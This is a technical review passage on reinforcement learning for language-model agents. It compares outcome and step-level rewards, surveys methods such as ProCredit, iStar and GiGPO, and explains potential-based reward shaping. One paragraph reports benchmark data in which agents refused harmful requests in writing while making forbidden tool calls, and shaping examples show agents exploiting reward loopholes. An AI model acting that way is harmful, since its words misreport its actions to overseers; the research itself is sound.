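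Since outcome data describe only whole trajectories, one would expect the error to depend on C_traj. Theorem 1 of Jia and colleagues proves that C_sa is enough. If 𝓡 contains the true reward function, then with probability at least 1−δ, and up to a constant factor, the error in the estimated value of π is at most

H^(3/2) × √( C_sa × log(|𝓡|/δ) / n )

Here |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions. To keep the error below ε, n has to grow in proportion to H³ C_sa / ε². If coverage stays the same, doubling the length of the task multiplies the required n by eight, whereas a bound based on C_traj could grow exponentially.

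The proof depends on Jia and colleagues' Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma, which shows that a small error in the totals under π_data remains fairly small under π. To sketch the idea, let f(s, a) be the error of the fitted reward at one step. The fit makes these errors nearly cancel along the trajectories in the data, but individual errors could be large and might not cancel under π.

The Markov property rules this out, because it means that the data combine the different ways of reaching a state with the different ways of continuing from it. If the error still to come varied a lot from one continuation to another, no fixed error in the earlier steps could cancel it every time, and some of the totals would be wrong. So for each state s, the error still to come must be close to a fixed number g(s), and

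f(s, a) ≈ g(s) − g(s′)

where s′ is the next state. Along any trajectory, the g(s′) from one step cancels the g(s) from the next. Only the value of g at the start remains, which is small because it equals the average error of the totals in the data. The small discrepancies in the approximation each involve one state, one action and one next state. Moving from π_data to π can therefore raise the average square of each discrepancy by a factor of at most C_sa, and there are only H of them to add up.

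The theorem supports outcome supervision in principle, but it answers a narrower question than the debate about step scores. It compares totals with the true rewards of each step, such as a 1 for every support ticket resolved. For the repair agent, the true reward of every step but the last is 0, so the two kinds of data contain the same information. The step scores in dispute there are estimates of whether a step made success more likely. (Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal step reward.)

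Choosing a policy also requires broader data than evaluating one. In the simplest version of the result, the data have to cover every policy the learner might choose, though Jia and colleagues say a more cautious algorithm can relax this requirement.

### When the agent collects its own data

An agent in training usually generates its own trajectories, so it has to find informative ones as well as learn from them. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove a matching result for this case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. The number of trajectories their algorithm needs to find a policy within ε of the best one grows as C_cov H³/ε², multiplied by a term for the complexity of the functions it has to learn. The coverability coefficient, C_cov, is the worst-case coverage over policies that the best possible data set would give.

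The algorithm picks a reward function and a value function together. It favours pairs that predict a high value from the start, but penalises pairs that fit the observed totals poorly or violate the Bellman equation. Fitting the rewards first and exploring afterwards, much as in the offline method, can fail completely. The wrong reward function can keep sending the agent to places where it learns nothing new, and in the worst case no number of trajectories is enough. The general algorithm is impractical to compute, but a simpler version works when actions have deterministic effects.

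Chen, Jia and colleagues also show that learning from outcome feedback can take exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards. They construct a two-step task in which the learner already knows how actions change the state, but the rewards depend on d unknown numbers. About d²/ε² attempts are enough with step rewards, whereas the number of attempts grows exponentially with d if the learner sees only the total.

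A toy example shows how an agent can learn much more slowly when it sees only its total reward. The agent has to guess a secret code of d switches, each on or off. The step 1 reward is half the share of switches that are right. The step 2 reward is half the share that are wrong, plus a bonus of 1/2 if the whole code is right. An agent that sees the step 1 reward can flip one switch at a time and needs about d attempts. The total is 1/2 unless the whole code is right, so an agent that sees only the total has to guess among all the possible codes, of which there are about 10¹⁵ with 50 switches.

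This is consistent with the positive result, because no data set can cover every code well in the toy example, so C_cov is 2^d. Outcome feedback is nearly as good as step rewards when a modest amount of data could cover everything the agent might do, but it can be far worse when the learner depends on patterns in the step rewards that disappear in their sum.

### When the state is the whole transcript

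The theorem is less useful for language models. Its advantage over a guarantee based on C_traj depends on many trajectories passing through the same state, so that the start of one can be combined with the end of another. When each token is an action, the state is the whole transcript so far, and trajectories that diverge never reach the same state again. The last state and action then contain the entire trajectory, so C_sa equals C_traj and the guarantee loses its main advantage.

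Small differences between policies compound quickly. If π is 10% more likely than the data policy to take each of the 64 actions in a trajectory, the ratio for that trajectory is 1.1⁶⁴, or about 450. If π is 1% more likely to choose each of 12,800 tokens, the ratio is about 10⁵⁵.

This weakens the guarantee, but learning may still be possible. Two repair attempts with different transcripts can leave identical files on the disk, and a learner that recognised this could still combine them. A neural network may do something similar when it generalises from one transcript to another, although the theorem doesn't establish how well. Methods such as GRPO also collect fresh attempts from a recent version of the policy, which keeps the mismatch small at each update. As described earlier, their difficulty is that a weak policy may never produce a success to learn from.

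### Deciding what counts as the outcome

So far the outcome has been taken as given, but someone has to choose it. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) rescored stored results from several benchmarks under different reporting rules, without rerunning any agent. Their reporting rules cover everything between the record of an attempt and the published score, such as how to grade an answer and how to treat a crashed run.

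| Benchmark | Rules compared | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | Beating the median entry, or winning a gold medal | Pass rate of 34.2% or 13.3% |
| τ-bench (tool use) | Final state of a database, or the tool calls made | Scores differ by up to 16.9 points |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed matching rules, or a model as judge | Scores differ by up to 4.2 points |
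| SWE-bench Verified | Counting missing patches as failures, or leaving them out | Gap between two agents of 15.6 or 13.3 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | Ways of extracting the answer | Scores differ by 1.0 point |

The largest difference, 20.9 points on MLE-Bench, comes from using two standards of success, winning gold and beating the median. Fewer entries win gold, as expected, but a reader who sees only "pass rate" can't tell which standard applies. The τ-bench result is more troubling because the choice of scoring rule reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One τ-bench rule judges the outcome and the others judge the path, so the disagreement is partly between outcome and process evaluation. Although the models are old, the reversal comes from the scoring rules.

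Masters and colleagues also examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models. None reported, alongside the headline score, how many runs had failed, crashed or been skipped. In training, the way these runs are handled changes what the agent learns. One library gives an attempt a reward of 0 if the reward function crashes, while another treats the reward as missing. If two of four attempts succeed but the reward function crashes on one of the successes, the first rule leads GRPO to give that attempt an advantage of −0.58, instead of the +1 it would have received without the crash. Training then makes the agent less likely to repeat a correct attempt.

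How an outcome is graded also depends on which part of the record the grader reads. Masters and colleagues reanalysed data from GAP, a benchmark that tests whether agents refuse harmful requests. The benchmark had judged the text of 4,855 responses safe, but 1,002 of those responses included a forbidden tool call. In 997 of the 1,002, the agent refused the request in writing while making the call. A grader that reads only the final message would pass all of them.

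## The case for scoring each step

The bad edit on turn 12 cut the repair agent's chance of success from 70% to 10%, so its exact step score would be −0.60. The other turns would score close to 0, so training would discourage the edit without discouraging the useful searches around it.

Step scores can also separate a near miss from a total failure, which lets GRPO learn even when every attempt in a group fails. Such groups are common early in training. *TRCA* reports that when a 1.5-billion-parameter model attempted several long tasks, 96.5% of the attempts failed and 85.6% of the groups contained no success. Yet human annotators and a language-model judge found something useful in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts. Outcome supervision would have discarded all of these useful actions, although the standard for usefulness was fairly low, since a valid operation could count.

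Step scores can also expose a success that came from faulty reasoning, which was the subject of the first large comparison.

### Early results in mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. One version learned from those of its own solutions that reached the right answer, and saw no human reasoning except five worked examples in its prompt. Another version imitated human-written solutions step by step.

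At test time, each version generated 96 solutions per problem and selected one by majority vote or with a reward model. An outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer is right, and a process reward model predicts whether the steps so far are right. To train the process model, annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels.

| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
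|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training gave similar final answers, but the model trained on final answers more often reached them by faulty steps. The faulty-step figures are noisy. The 19.8%, for instance, falls to 7.9% if both raters must object to a step and rises to 31.7% if one objection is enough. Final-answer training did little harm to a model that had first imitated human solutions. Its rate of faulty steps was 3.7% when an outcome reward model chose among its solutions.

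The outcome reward model was fairly good at judging steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside maths, where a wrong step is more likely to lead to a good result.

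In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI found a much clearer advantage for step labels, using models based on GPT-4 and a harder set of problems, MATH. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The process reward model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 0.98 give a score of 0.82, and lowering one of them to 0.2 reduces the score to 0.17. Choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, the model picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. With 100 solutions per question from recent science and maths exams, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

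Each model in that comparison had an advantage in its training data. The outcome model had trained on about ten times as many solutions, while the annotators for the process model had concentrated on convincing wrong ones, which are more informative. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the test with small models that all trained on the same solutions, using the large process model in place of human labellers. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. The labels stopped at the first mistake, so for a correct solution they gave no more information than the outcome did. For a wrong solution, they added only the location of the first mistake, which was enough to improve the results.

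The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Lightman and colleagues report that a small amount of step supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which matches the earlier result. They also report that step supervision performs better than outcome supervision as the number of labels grows.

Neither study showed that step scores train a better policy. Lightman and colleagues never trained the model that wrote the solutions. Uesato and colleagues did, and training against the process model left 12.9% of final answers wrong, compared with 12.7% for the outcome model. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) also cites a finding that the early reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Later researchers used step scores more often in training, replaced most of the human labels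 with automatic ones and applied the scores to agents. By July 2026, Zhang had counted 56 methods of credit assignment for language models, 31 of them wholly or partly for single agents.

### Where step scores come from

Methods that all go by the name of process supervision can measure quite different things:

| Source of the score | What it measures | Signal if every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
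| Human labels | Whether a person finds the step correct | Yes |
| Sampled continuations | How often the policy succeeds from that point | Only if a continuation succeeds |
| Trained process reward model | A predicted label or success rate | Yes |
| Rubric or model judge | Whether the step meets written criteria | Yes |
| Identical states | Which action led to better outcomes from the same state | No |
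| Implicit reward | Whether an action is typical of better attempts | Yes, if other tasks had successes |
| Acceptance checks | How much of the task is complete | Yes, if progress differs |

A step can be correct without being useful. A person labeling steps for correctness would approve a valid algebra step even if it led nowhere. The success rate of sampled continuations comes closer to the state value, V, than a correctness label does. Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method that *LeanPRM* (2026) describes, scores a step this way, by having a model finish the solution several times from that step and checking the final answers. If 7 of 10 continuations succeed after turn 11 of a repair attempt and 1 of 10 after turn 12, the estimated effect of turn 12 is −0.60.

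This method needs no human labels, but it takes a lot of computing. Scoring one 60-turn attempt with 10 continuations after every turn would take up to 17,700 further turns, and a success rate of 70% estimated from 10 continuations would still have a standard error of 14 percentage points. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses tree search to collect such labels at a larger scale.

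Continuations are also harder to run for an agent than for a maths solution. A proof can be continued from its text alone, whereas a repair attempt also depends on files and running processes. Zhang proves that if an engineer restores the same state, tries the agent's action and an alternative, and continues both in the same way, the average difference in return is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect under that procedure. If the state isn't restored, the engineer may be unable to tell even whether the action helps or does harm. Suppose a hidden setting is on half the time, the agent restarts a server exactly when it is on, and every attempt succeeds. The logs would look the same in two different cases. In one, restarting always works and leaving the server alone fails when the setting is on, so restarting helps on average. In the other, leaving the server alone always works and restarting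 fails when the setting is off, so restarting does harm on average.

A trained process reward model has learned from earlier data to predict the label for each step, so it doesn't need to run continuations for every new one. For maths, those labels can come from people or from a proof checker, as in LeanPRM. For agents, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so its worth has to be judged from eventual outcomes. The model is then close to a critic that predicts V, and its scores are reliable only to the extent that it predicts V accurately.

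### Rubrics and model judges

Written criteria let a designer reward a step for reasons other than its predicted effect on the outcome. In TRCA, a language model writes the criteria for each type of task before training starts. A step earns credit for revealing relevant evidence or completing a required operation, and loses credit if the environment can't execute its action. A step earns part of the credit only for meeting conditions that no earlier step in the attempt has met, because an agent could otherwise keep earning it by repeating itself.

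*ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model to judge every turn during training. The judge receives the task, up to five earlier turns, and the current turn with the environment's response. It labels whether the turn made progress, used known information properly, and complied with the task's requirements. Progress is worth +0.5 and proper use of information +0.3, while a severe failure on either counts −0.6. The turn's score is the larger positive value plus the worse negative one.

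In one example, a user asks an agent to remove a song from every playlist. The agent removes it from one playlist but overlooks another it had already seen. The turn gets +0.5 for progress and −0.6 for misusing information, or −0.1 in total. A single verdict of "good" or "bad" would have reflected only the progress or only the mistake.

With a 9-billion-parameter model, ProCAP completed 73.5% of the AppWorld test tasks, compared with 61.7% for GRPO. With a 4-billion-parameter model, its lead was only 2.1 points, and it did 3 points worse than GRPO on the easier of the two test sets. A judge can score steps on criteria that no program can check, but its labels are still opinions.

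### Comparing identical states

If several attempts pass through the same state, their outcomes can show which action was better there. GiGPO, a 2025 method, groups the actions taken from that state and compares each one's return with the group's average. Suppose eight repair attempts reach the same fork. Four take route A, and two of them succeed. The other four take route B, and three succeed. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the group's average is 0.625, so choosing route A scores −0.125 on average and choosing route B scores +0.125, before any rescaling. GiGPO adds this comparison to the usual one between whole attempts.

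*SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same overlap differently. If two or more attempts contain the same action with the same recent history and result, SALT gives that step the average of their advantages. In a group where one of four attempts succeeds, GRPO gives the success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Under SALT, a step shared by all four gets 0, and a step shared by the success and one failure gets +0.58. Steps that appear in only one attempt keep that attempt's advantage. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding SALT to GRPO raised the success rate from 81.8% to 85.2% in ALFWorld and from 72.2% to 74.7% in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

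These methods need no judge and add little computation. But they redistribute the outcome reward, so they have nothing to redistribute when every attempt fails. They also depend on states that recur, as pages often do when two agents shop on the same website. States recur less in programming, where two agents rewriting the same program soon have different files.

### Implicit rewards

A step score can also come from comparing two language models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, introduce a method called iStar, which trains a scoring model alongside the agent. The scoring model sees pairs of attempts at the same task, one better than the other, and learns to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. An action's score is then

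r_t = β log [ π_score(a_t | history) / π_old(a_t | history) ]

where π_old is a recent version of the agent and β sets the scale. If the scoring model gives an action a probability of 0.2 and the agent gave it 0.1, the score is 0.69β.

The log-probability of the agent's side of an attempt is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, so training the scoring model on whole attempts also gives a score for each step. The difference between two attempts' total scores predicts which is better. Comparisons between attempts directly constrain only these totals, so how the model divides a total among the steps depends on what it has learned from other attempts that share some of the same actions.

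Over three training runs, iStar reached a success rate of 86.5% in WebShop, compared with 84.1% for GiGPO and 77.4% for RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that uses only outcomes. In a visual version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, iStar reached 91.7%, compared with 86.3% for RLOO and 85.9% for GiGPO. iStar needs only a ranking of attempts, so it also works for conversations, where no program can check the result, though the gains there were smaller. In difficult role-played negotiations and similar scenes, the best model's score on a ten-point scale rose from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o.

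### Rerunning the acceptance checks

Many agent tasks already come with a program that decides success by running several checks on the final state. ProCredit, the method of Ma and colleagues, runs those checks after every turn as well. Progress Φ_t is the fraction of checks that pass after turn t, counting only checks that fail at the start. The reward for a turn is the change in progress:

r_t = c (Φ_t − Φ_{t−1})

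The researchers set c to 0.5. A turn that reads a file leaves progress unchanged and earns 0, and a turn that undoes earlier work earns a negative reward. Calculating these rewards doesn't require a model to estimate whether the agent is getting closer to its goal.

The rewards enter training in two places. First, each attempt gets a total score, S = R + c Φ_T, where R is the outcome and Φ_T the final progress, and GRPO's usual formula compares these totals across attempts. Second, each turn gets the outcome plus the progress rewards from that turn onward:

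G_t = R + c (Φ_T − Φ_{t−1})

Ma and colleagues take each turn's G_t, subtract the average G_t over all turns of all attempts at the task, and add the result to the attempt's advantage. They don't discount, which worked better in their own tests.

In their example, a user wants the wake-up alarm moved to 06:00 and the alarms called Gym and Work turned off. Attempt A reads the list of alarms and declares the task complete. Attempt B changes the time and turns off Gym but forgets Work. Attempt C does everything. The total scores are 0, 0.333 and 1.5, which give advantages of −0.776, −0.353 and +1.129. Adding the turn-level part gives:

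| Action | Attempt A | Attempt B | Attempt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the list | −1.443 | −0.686 | +1.962 |
| Set the alarm to 06:00 | – | −0.686 | +1.962 |
| Turn off Gym | – | −0.853 | +1.795 |
| Turn off Work | – | – | +1.629 |
| Declare completion | −1.443 | −1.019 | +1.462 |

With outcomes alone, every turn of A and B would get the same penalty. With a score for each step, B's penalties are smaller than A's, and B's largest falls on the turn where it stopped too early. Each turn that passes a check scores 0.167 more than the turn after it. Reading the list changes nothing, so that turn scores the same as the next one.

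B's useful actions still have negative scores, because B did worse than the group as a whole. Training makes setting the alarm more likely only because C did it too. If the group contained only A and B, the agent would learn nothing from GRPO, while ProCredit would score B's turns between +0.57 and +0.90 and A's turns at −0.85. That would teach the agent to do more of the task but also reinforce B's decision to stop early.

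### Results in AppWorld

Ma and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 90 AppWorld tasks and tested them on 168 similar tasks and 417 harder ones, some involving apps the agent had not seen. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs, with the standard deviation. The middle column shows results for a method that adds final progress to each attempt's total score but gives every turn the same advantage.

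| Parameters and test set | GRPO | GRPO with final progress | ProCredit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, similar | 66.3 ± 1.3 | 65.4 ± 4.1 | 71.5 ± 0.5 |
| 9 billion, similar | 72.8 ± 1.0 | 74.8 ± 2.5 | 78.2 ± 2.6 |
| 35 billion, similar | 75.0 ± 0.6 | 76.4 ± 1.4 | 78.7 ± 0.9 |
| 4 billion, harder | 46.5 ± 0.7 | 47.8 ± 2.4 | 53.0 ± 0.5 |
| 9 billion, harder | 60.8 ± 2.4 | 62.2 ± 3.0 | 63.9 ± 0.5 |
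| 35 billion, harder | 66.7 ± 3.7 | 65.1 ± 1.0 | 68.1 ± 4.0 |

Adding final progress to the total score lowered the average in two of the six comparisons and raised it by at most two points in the others. This weak result is surprising because the extra score separates near misses from total failures and gives a signal in many groups where every attempt fails. ProCredit gives each attempt the same total score and does better in all six comparisons, by 1.7 to 6.1 points. The gain therefore seems to come from crediting progress to the turns that made it, which mattered more here than grading failures.

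ProCredit's advantage over other outcome-based methods shrinks as models get larger. On the similar tasks, it beat the best of them by 4.1 points with the smallest model, about 1 point with the middle one and 0.2 points with the largest. Ma and colleagues suggest that larger models fail less often, so partial progress adds less. In ProCredit's training runs, progress differed between attempts in 54.9% of the groups without a success for the smallest model and 38.6% for the middle one, and the remaining groups still gave no useful comparison.

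ToolSandbox, a second environment, also showed gains over GRPO of 2.4 to 3.6 points, but the test there had only 21 tasks.

GiGPO did worse than ProCredit at all three sizes on the similar tasks, even with the same progress rewards and no discount. The researchers treated two states as identical if the same checks passed in both, and grouped turns from identical states together. But the agent might have logged in to an app in one state and not in the other, so turns in the same group could require different actions.

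ProCredit needs checks that can run on unfinished work, and enough of them to show gradual progress. When a bug makes one test fail, progress goes from 0 to 1 on a single turn, and the 30 turns spent finding the cause get no credit for progress. They do get credit for the later success, because G_t includes the outcome, but ProCredit can't distinguish a good search from a pointless one.

### Combining step scores with the outcome

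A designer who has both outcome scores and step scores can add them before comparing attempts. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that votes +1, 0 or −1 on an action based on its result. The turn's reward is the outcome score plus the average vote. In tests of tool use, the agent trained this way had an accuracy of 0.25, compared with 0.19 for training on outcomes alone. For an agent that operates a graphical interface, the accuracy was 0.33 compared with 0.31, measured on the training tasks.

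Adding the scores assumes that they are on comparable scales. If success counts 1 and failure 0, a turn with a unanimous +1 in a failed attempt gets the same reward as a neutral turn in a successful one. The designer may not have meant a unanimous +1 to count as much as a completed task.

iStar instead normalises the outcomes and the step scores separately and adds the resulting advantages:

A_t = A_outcome + α A_step

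Normalising outcomes and step scores separately makes their relative weight, α, explicit. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5 and step scores one of 0.05, adding the raw scores would give the steps little influence, while normalising them separately with α = 1 gives both the same spread. Liu and colleagues compared methods in WebShop, with one training run per method. Success was 76.6% with outcomes alone, 81.3% when they added the raw rewards and 89.1% when they added the advantages. However, normalising also magnifies step scores that differ only by noise. ProCredit avoids this by not dividing its turn scores by their standard deviation.

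Any score that adds progress to the final outcome lets progress make up for failure at some rate. With ProCredit's total score, suppose one policy completes 50% of its attempts and makes no progress in the rest, while another completes 40% and passes two thirds of the checks in the rest. The first averages 0.75 and the second 0.80, so training favors the second even though it succeeds less often. Ma and colleagues prove that a successful attempt always outscores a failed one, and that the best policy stays the same if some policy can always complete the task. For tasks that no policy can always complete, they accept this trade-off as the purpose of scoring partial work. The theory of potential-based shaping describes step rewards that avoid the trade-off.

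Gating is a stricter method in which the designer multiplies step scores by the outcome, so that a step earns credit only if the attempt succeeds. This prevents an agent from getting credit for promising work it never finishes, but it discards the signal from step scores in groups where every attempt fails. Gating therefore suits tasks that the agent already completes fairly often.

A gate can also withhold credit from bad steps in successful attempts. Zhong and colleagues describe MGR, which multiplies rewards so that an invalid action can't earn positive credit from a later success. Their own method, ProCAP, caps the step score at −0.9 if the turn violates a core requirement, however much progress it made. This assumes that the judge recognises violations reliably, since a good step wrongly labelled a violation would score −0.9 or lower. ProCAP then adds the outcome's advantage to the step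 score, so a turn with a violation can still have a positive total in a rare successful attempt.

A designer can also start with a large α, the weight on the step scores, and lower it to 0 during training. The step scores then help the agent learn while successes are rare, and the final outcome determines what it learns later. ProCredit helped larger models less, which fits this idea, although Ma and colleagues kept their weight fixed. Lowering α relies on early step scores leading the agent towards methods that can succeed, and on later training being able to undo any bad habits the agent picked up from them. If α reaches 0 too soon, many groups will still contain no success, and the agent will again learn nothing from them.

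## Step scores that leave the best policy unchanged

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It collected rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

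*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), illustrates the problem with a short row of positions that ends at the goal. Each move scores −1, and reaching the goal scores 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward then scores 2 and a move back scores −1, so the agent gains 1 from every round trip and does best by never reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move back, a round trip scores −2, as it did without the bonus.

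Designers who don't want to rely on later training to undo such habits can limit themselves to step scores that provably don't change which policy is best.

### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards to guide a learning agent is known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of it that is always safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. A step from s to s′ then earns its usual reward plus

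F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted sum of these bonuses is

Σ γ^t [γ Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms have weight γ^t, so they cancel. If the potential at the end is 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy's return from s₀ changes by this same amount, so the whole ranking stays the same.

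Suppose the repair agent's designer sets Φ to 0 at the start, 0.3 once the agent has found the faulty function, 0.6 once it has rewritten the function, and 0 after submission. With γ = 0.9, an attempt of three steps earns these bonuses:

| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Bonus | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the function | 0 | 0.3 | +0.27 | +0.270 |
| Rewrite it | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.24 | +0.216 |
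| Submit | 0.6 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.486 |

The last column adds up to 0. An agent that submits immediately, without looking at the code, also gets 0 from the bonuses, so the two attempts' total scores can differ only because of the test result.

The agent can't gain by rewriting the function, restoring the old version and rewriting it again. Without discounting, the rewrite earns 0.3 and the restoration loses 0.3, so the loop earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the loop alone earns −0.057, but it also delays the deduction of 0.60 at submission, so the total over the whole attempt is again 0. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the common claim that a loop generates no shaping reward. Single steps in a loop can earn a positive bonus, but the best policy stays the same because the bonuses add up to the same total for every policy.

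The same result holds state by state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for Q gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Klassen notes that this identity holds for every policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal in the shaped task is also nearly optimal in the original. Shaping lowers both Q and V by Φ(s), so every advantage is unchanged.

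Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus that depends only on single transitions and is not potential-based changes the best policy in some environment. Potential-based bonuses are therefore the only ones of this kind that are certain to be safe when the designer knows nothing about the environment. In a particular task, other bonuses may be harmless, such as one for an action that was already the best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies of a given task.

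The potential may also change during training, for example if a model estimates it and engineers keep retraining that model. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 theorem by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko, under which the guarantee still holds if each bonus uses the old state's potential at the time the agent leaves it and the new state's potential at the time the agent arrives. The potential added when the agent arrives in a state then equals the potential subtracted when it leaves, so the terms still cancel.

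If the potential depends on the action, Q′(s, a) is Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so an agent that picks the action with the highest Q′ may pick the wrong one. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it chooses.

### The potential at the end

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows what can go wrong if the potential at the end of an episode isn't 0. In its example, an agent can finish in one of two states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the last step earns 1000γ in the first state and 100 + 10γ in the second, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

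The potential of the final state has to be 0, so that the last step cancels the bonuses the agent has accumulated. Giving no bonus on the last step, as Grześ himself once proposed, only moves the problem one step back, since the states just before the two endings can also have different potentials. The final potential must also be 0 when a step limit ends an attempt. If a repair agent runs out of turns with the function rewritten but not submitted, its last bonus should be −0.6, even though the same state has a potential of 0.6 in an attempt that continues.

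When γ = 1, any constant end potential works as well as 0, because it adds the same amount to every attempt. Klassen's example gives the goal a potential of 9, which does no harm. When γ is below 1, a constant end potential k adds γ^N k, which depends on the attempt's length N. With γ = 0.999, repair route B is worth 0.754 and route A 0.687. Ignoring the start term they share, an end potential of 2 raises these values to 2.638 and 2.647. The worse route now scores higher because it ends sooner, so its 2 is discounted less.

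If reaching the goal is the only thing that earns a reward, a zero end potential gives every attempt that misses the goal the same return, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out. A repair agent that rewrote the right function but made one slip gets the same total as one that never opened a file. GRPO in its basic form gains nothing from shaping with a zero end potential, because the shaping lowers every attempt's total by Φ(s₀) and subtracting the group's mean removes the change. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions* keeps non-zero end potentials in the hope of faster learning, which gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. ProCredit also keeps a non-zero end potential so that partial work counts.

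### When shaping and training use different discount factors

The cancellation also requires the same γ in the bonus as in the return. Suppose the bonus uses γ_F and the training algorithm discounts with γ. With a zero end potential, the sum of the bonuses is then

−Φ(s₀) + (γ_F − γ) Σ γ^(t−1) Φ(s_t)

where the sum runs over the states between the start and the end. The extra term depends on what the agent does. If γ_F is larger than γ, the agent earns something for every step it spends in a promising state, and if γ_F is smaller, it pays.

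This is an easy mistake because the natural way to reward progress is to take the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which means γ_F = 1. Suppose the training algorithm uses γ = 0.95 and the repair agent has reached a state with a potential of 0.6, where its patch has a 40% chance of passing. Submitting now is worth 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. A turn that changes nothing scores 0, so wasting 30 turns before submitting is worth −0.20 × 0.95³⁰, or −0.04, and the agent does better by stalling. With γ_F = 0.95, each idle turn scores −0.03 and the same delay is worth −0.51, which is worse than submitting now.

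The opposite mistake penalizes long tasks. If the bonus uses a discount factor of 0.95 and the training algorithm doesn't discount, each turn spent in a state with a potential of 0.6 lowers the total score by 0.03. Forty extra turns there subtract 1.2, which is more than the reward for a successful repair.

The discounted AppWorld runs combined plain differences in progress with γ = 0.95, so they had this mismatch. It favours making progress early and keeping it, which may have added to the losses in those runs. Ma and colleagues attribute the losses to the discount itself. Since they changed only γ, their experiment can't separate the two effects.

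### Advantages as step rewards

Shaping adds bonuses to the original reward. It is also possible to replace the reward altogether. Let μ be any fixed policy, good or bad, and let A_μ be its advantage function. The performance difference lemma, which Jia and colleagues take from a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade and John Langford, says that for any other policy π

J(π) − J(μ) = E_π [ Σ A_μ(s_t, a_t) ]

where the average is over the trajectories that π produces, without discounting. The proof uses the same cancellation as before. The advantage of an action is the average of r + V_μ(s′) − V_μ(s). When one adds this up along a trajectory, the values in between cancel and leave the return minus V_μ(s₀), whose average is J(π) − J(μ).

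At the fork between the two repair routes, the policy that picks each route half the time has a value of 0.75, and route B has an advantage of +0.05. A policy that always takes route B but otherwise behaves the same way gains 0.05 at the fork and, on average, nothing afterwards. Adding this gain to 0.75 gives 0.80, which is the correct value of the new policy.

Since J(μ) does not depend on π, the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest true value. Jia and colleagues conclude that the advantage function of any policy can serve as the step reward. A designer can therefore also add exact advantages to the outcome with any positive weight α. The total is then (1 + α)J(π) − αJ(μ), which ranks policies in the same order as J.

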